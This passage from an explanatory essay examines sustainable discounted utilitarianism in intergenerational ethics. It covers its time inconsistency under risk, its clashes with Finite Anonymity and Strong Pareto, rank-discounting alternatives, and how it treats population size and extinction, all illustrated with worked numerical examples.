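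### Risk and changing rankings

Dietz and Asheim apply SDU to the utility stream of each of 1,000 possible futures and then average the resulting values. They could instead have averaged each generation's utility across the futures and then applied SDU once, to the stream of averages. Under DU, both methods give the same result.

Under SDU, the value of an uncertain future can depend on whether one values each possible utility stream before averaging or averages each generation's utility first. Suppose the present has a utility of 5 and all later generations will have either 10 or 0, with equal chances. At δ = 0.9, the good stream is worth 9.5 and the bad one 0, for an average of 4.75. If one averages utilities first, every generation has 5 and the value is 5. Valuing each stream first gives more weight to the bad stream, because the present's utility of 5 adds nothing to that stream's value.

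The climate results depend on whether utility is averaged across the runs before or after SDU is applied. If average utility never falls from one decade to the next, averaging first would make SDU and DU agree completely. Dietz and Asheim defend averaging afterwards by arguing that no future person has an expected utility across the runs, because the people who would be born into a ruined climate are not the people who would be born into a stable one. They add that the axioms behind either method remain to be worked out.

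They illustrate a drawback of their method with an example at δ = 0.5. A safe policy gives a utility of 1 in every period. A gamble also gives 1 in periods 0, 1 and 2, but from period 3 on it gives either 5 forever or 0 forever, with equal chances.

| Evaluated in | Gamble, good outcome | Gamble, bad outcome | Gamble, average | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
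| Period 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

SDU ranks the safe policy above the gamble in period 0 but below it in period 2, although nobody has learned anything new in between. Under DU the gamble is better at every date. The ranking changes under SDU because a utility of 1 before a collapse has no weight, while the same utility before a boom lowers the value of the stream. There are three such periods ahead in period 0 and only one in period 2. In this example the rule therefore recommends the most caution about a disaster when it is furthest away. A planner who rejects the gamble in period 0 can expect successors who follow the same rule to accept it in period 2 if it is still available.

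SDU's rankings are inconsistent over time only when the future is uncertain. Dietz and Asheim accept this inconsistency partly because averaging first can, in principle, also lead to inconsistent choices. They could restore consistency by having later planners take account of earlier generations' utility. But then the right policy in period 2 could depend on how well people lived in periods 0 and 1, even though no decision can still affect those periods.

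## Which objections the rule answers, and what it gives up

Philosophers seem to have published little direct criticism of SDU. Most objections to it are objections to discounting in general, and others follow from its formula. The numerical examples below are derived from the formulas, not taken from the papers on SDU, and use δ = 0.9 unless another value is given.

### Equal treatment of generations

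Ramsey objected that discounting gives people less weight because of when they live. SDU answers this objection when the future is worse off than the present, but not when it is better off. The stream 4, 1, then 5 for ever is worth 4.54, while 1, 4, then 5 for ever is worth 4.51. The streams differ only in the order of their first two utilities, so SDU violates Finite Anonymity, the axiom that swapping the utilities of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good.

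The bias grows with distance. Suppose the first generation has 5, the next 49 have 9, the 51st has 4 and everyone later has 10. Raising the first generation to 6 by reducing the 51st to 0 would increase the value of the stream from 8.60 to 8.70. The first generation has a weight of 0.1 because it is poorer than the future as a whole, while the 51st has a weight of about 0.0005. SDU protects strongly against a lasting decline, but it gives almost no protection to a single poor generation far in the future among rich ones.

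Rank-discounted utilitarianism avoids this. In *Justifying social discounting*, Zuber and Asheim rank the generations from worst off to best off and discount by rank. The worst-off generation gets a weight of 0.1 no matter when it lives, the next worst-off gets 0.09, and so on. Both of the streams with 1 and 4 are then worth 4.51, and the trade at the expense of the 51st generation lowers the value by 0.31. Some streams can't be ranked this way. If the first generation has 10 and all later ones have 4, the 10 would have to come after infinitely many 4s. When a stream settles at a constant level, the rule ignores anything that earlier generations have above that level, so this stream is worth 4, as under SDU.

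Unlike SDU, rank-discounting gives up time consistency when there is no uncertainty, as Asheim notes. Suppose the first generation has 30, everyone from the fourth on will have 100, and the two generations in between will have either 0 and 60 or 26 and 30. Counting all generations, rank-discounting values the first option at 80.5 and the second at 80.6. Once the first generation has died and the planner leaves it out, the values are 86.4 and 86.3, so the ranking reverses. This happens because the 60 moves from third-lowest to second-lowest and so gets more weight. Under SDU, the ranking of two futures never depends on what earlier generations had.

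SDU also violates Strong Pareto, because raising the present's utility does not make a stream better when the present is already better off than the future. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no rule that assigns a number to every infinite stream can satisfy both Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto. Economists already knew this for continuous rules, but Basu and Mitra's proof did not require continuity.

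Utilities of 0 and 1 are enough to show why. There are as many fractions between 0 and 1 as there are generations, so give each generation its own fraction. For any cut-off between 0 and 1, take the stream in which generations with a fraction below the cut-off have 1 and all others have 0. By Strong Pareto, raising one of the 0s to 1 gives a better stream, so the two streams' values have a gap between them. A higher cut-off gives a 1 to infinitely many more generations, so its stream is better than the improved stream at the lower cut-off. Showing this may require swapping the utilities of two generations, which Finite Anonymity permits. The gaps for different cut-offs therefore never overlap, and each contains a fraction that lies in no other gap. This is a contradiction, because there are more cut-offs than fractions.

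Discounted utilitarianism (DU) keeps Strong Pareto and gives up Finite Anonymity. Rank-discounting treats all generations alike, but keeps Strong Pareto only among streams whose wellbeing levels can be rearranged from lowest to highest. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU) satisfies neither axiom in general, although the theorem requires giving up only one.

Someone who wants both axioms cannot rank outcomes by assigning them numbers. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) says that complete rankings satisfying both axioms exist, but that nobody can describe one explicitly. Goodman and Lederman prefer an incomplete ranking, which adds up the differences between two outcomes person by person and ranks them only if the order of adding makes no difference. They prove that, when an outcome contains only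 finitely many utility levels, no ranking that meets their conditions can compare more pairs. Their ranking cannot compare 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, …, for example. SDU ranks these two streams as equally good, but it also ranks them as no better than 0 for ever. The incomplete ranking, however, is a form of undiscounted utilitarianism, so it brings back the demand for extreme sacrifice.

### How much a poor generation must give up

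SDU and DU set the same limit on what a poor generation owes to richer successors, and that limit depends on δ. Giving up one unit requires a gain for each later generation of 0.11 units at δ = 0.9 but a full unit at δ = 0.5, and the axioms allow either value. In Asheim's growth models, the best path is close to the undiscounted utilitarian one, where that exists, if δ is close to 1, while a low enough δ keeps all generations at the same level. Dietz and Asheim say that the right discount rate for SDU needs a new discussion, which they leave to others.

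Asheim proposes choosing the parameters by asking what growth rate seems right in a simple economy. One such judgement does not settle δ, because η also affects growth. In the fixed-return economy with A = 1.2, consumption grows equally fast with δ = 0.9 and η = 2, with δ = 0.95 and η = 3.4, and with δ = 0.85 and η of about 0.5. If A drops to 1.1, the pair with δ = 0.95 still gives 1.3% growth, while the other two give none. Asheim notes that judgements about two economies would determine both parameters. People who disagree about how much the poor should sacrifice will presumably disagree about those judgements too.

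Asheim also links SDU to an argument by Roemer, who holds that each generation has a right to be as well off as later ones. A generation may waive this right so that its descendants can live better, but it may not override their right. For Asheim, SDU captures the idea that we must help future generations who are worse off than us, but may choose whether to make them better off than us.

This fits the first half of the rule better than the second. When the gain to later generations is large enough, SDU ranks the stream with the sacrifice higher, and a planner who must choose the highest-ranked stream cannot decline the sacrifice. Making it voluntary would require an additional principle that sometimes permits people to choose a worse outcome.

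### Ignoring generations that are better off

Suppose a thousand generations have 10 and everyone after them has 1. Under SDU this stream is worth 1, and it would still be worth 1 if the first thousand generations had only 2. DU ranks the first stream far higher. It seems odd that eight more units for each of a thousand generations should make no difference when nobody else would lose anything.

Dietz and Asheim acknowledge this loss of sensitivity as a drawback of Hammond Equity for the Future. They reply that economists since Peter Diamond in 1965 have repeatedly found conflicts between such fairness conditions and sensitivity to every generation. In SDU, the loss follows from the axiom together with continuity.

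Even without continuity, Strong Pareto and Hammond Equity for the Future conflict if every stream must still have a number. For each level b below 6, consider two streams that stay at b for ever after the first period, one starting at 6 and the other at 10. Strong Pareto requires the second to have a higher value, which leaves an interval between the two values. Hammond Equity for the Future implies that the intervals for different levels of b do not overlap. There are uncountably many such levels, so there are again too many intervals to fit on the number line.

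A ranking that assigns no numbers to streams can keep Strong Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*, construct one that also satisfies Hammond's original condition, which favours the worse off of any two generations. Their construction works if utility can take only whole-number values from 0 upwards, or more generally if every set of possible levels has a lowest member. Two streams are compared first at the lowest level, by finding the first generation that is at or below that level in one stream and above it in the other. The stream in which that generation is above the level ranks higher. If there is no such generation, the comparison moves up to the next level. This ranks the thousand generations at 10 above the thousand at 2, because the first difference appears at level 2.

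This ranking also has drawbacks. It rules out lowering a present generation from 4 to 3, even if that would raise every later generation from 10 to 1,000. It also violates Finite Anonymity, since it ranks 2, 1, then 2 for ever above 1, 2, then 2 for ever. The restriction on utility levels matters because Dubey and Laguzzi show that if the possible levels include an endless descending series such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on, nobody can explicitly construct a ranking that satisfies Hammond's condition and also counts a gain for everyone as an improvement.

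Hammond Equity for the Future is a weaker condition, so it allows a simpler repair, which is to rank streams by SDU and break ties by DU. For streams that stay within fixed limits, this combined ranking satisfies both Hammond Equity for the Future and Strong Pareto, though no single number can represent it. It ranks the stream with a thousand generations at 10 first as long as everyone later has exactly 1.

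The repair removes the waste, but SDU still gives priority to worse-off later generations. If the thousand generations at 2 were followed by 1.001 for ever instead of 1, that stream would rank higher, with or without the tie-break. Each of the thousand would give up eight units so that each later generation could gain a thousandth of a unit. As with Hammond Equity for the Future, a utilitarian can defend this only if the small gains never end. How convincing SDU is here therefore depends on whether one takes the endless future literally.

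### Population size and extinction

Asheim and Mitra's original rule does not account for population size, and it assumes that every generation exists. Dietz and Asheim extend it to a changing population by weighting each generation by its number of people as well as by the discount factor. They divide by the total weight so that present utility and future welfare remain comparable. If the population doubles from the next generation on and then stays constant, the present generation's weight falls from 10% to about 5%. Each later person needs to gain only about half as much as before to justify a sacrifice of one unit per person now.

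The paper calls this approach classical utilitarianism, a term that normally implies that adding happy people makes the world better. In its model, policy does not affect population size, so dividing by the total weight cannot distort the comparison. But if a policy does affect population size, the formula behaves like an average, so a world where everyone has a utility of 10 is worth 10 whether it contains a billion people or a trillion.

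The same holds for how long humanity lasts. If generations after an extinction have no members, one generation at 10 followed by extinction is worth 10, which is the same as 10 for ever and more than 10 followed by 9 for ever, which is worth 9. Dietz and Asheim do not apply their formula to extinction, and few people would accept this result.

One could instead use the original rule and give generations that never exist a utility of 0. If nobody's utility is below 0, every stream that ends in extinction is then worth 0, however late extinction comes. Dietz and Asheim's method handles uncertainty by valuing each possible stream before averaging, so only futures in which humanity survives forever would add to a policy's value. If the risk of extinction per generation never falls below some positive level, eternal survival has a probability of zero and all policies tie.

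If eternal survival is possible, this version can be extremely demanding. Suppose the present generation has 8, later generations will have 10 if they exist, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving for ever. The expected value is 4.9. If the present generation gave up everything it had to raise the chance to 55%, the expected value would be 4.95, so it should make that sacrifice.

The case for longtermism often rests on the enormous number of people who could live if humanity avoids extinction. SDU does not support that argument without a further principle about the value of additional lives, because neither version of the rule counts those lives one by one. The value SDU gives to improving future lives depends on how well off future people will be. If utility will eventually fall to 4 and stay there, raising that final level to 5 adds a full unit to the value of the stream, even if the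 fall is a thousand generations away, as long as everyone before it has more than 5. If utility will keep rising, an extra unit for every generation from fifty generations on adds only 0.005. Under SDU, preventing a permanent decline is therefore worth more than making a prosperous distant future more prosperous.

Rank-discounting has a more developed theory of population. Asheim and Zuber extend it to populations of different sizes and show that it avoids the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The weights of all ranks have a finite sum, so even infinitely many lives barely worth living can add only limited value.

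Neither size nor duration captures differences between people who live at the same time. Climate change could make some people much poorer than anyone is today while the average person becomes richer. Dietz and Asheim give marginal farming regions in Africa and low-lying coasts in South and Southeast Asia as examples. They expect SDU to differ more from DU in a model that tracks such groups separately, because SDU would in effect stop discounting the losses of the worst affected.

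### Priority for the worse off and special ties

Asheim justifies the discount in SDU on the grounds that earlier generations are worse off, not that people are impatient. Some philosophers instead defend discounting by appeal to partiality. Andreas Mogensen has explored whether closer ties to nearer generations, like those between parents and children, could justify it. Harry Lloyd argues that closeness in time itself strengthens some moral duties.

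These defences do not depend on who is better off. Parents may put their own child first even if the child is richer than a stranger's, so a defender of partiality would normally give the present generation some extra weight even when it is better off, but SDU gives it none in that case. Partiality also rests on special ties, which differ from one generation to the next because our grandchildren are someone else's children, while Dietz and Asheim present SDU as a way to serve all generations from an impartial perspective.

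Yet SDU's weights do not fully match Asheim's rationale. In the stream 4, 1, then 5 for ever, the first generation gets slightly more weight than the second, although the second is poorer. Priority for the worse off cannot explain this, and rank-discounting, which does follow that priority, gives the second generation more weight. Special ties to nearer people could explain it, but anyone defending SDU this way would also have to explain why those ties stop mattering once the nearer people are better off than future people.
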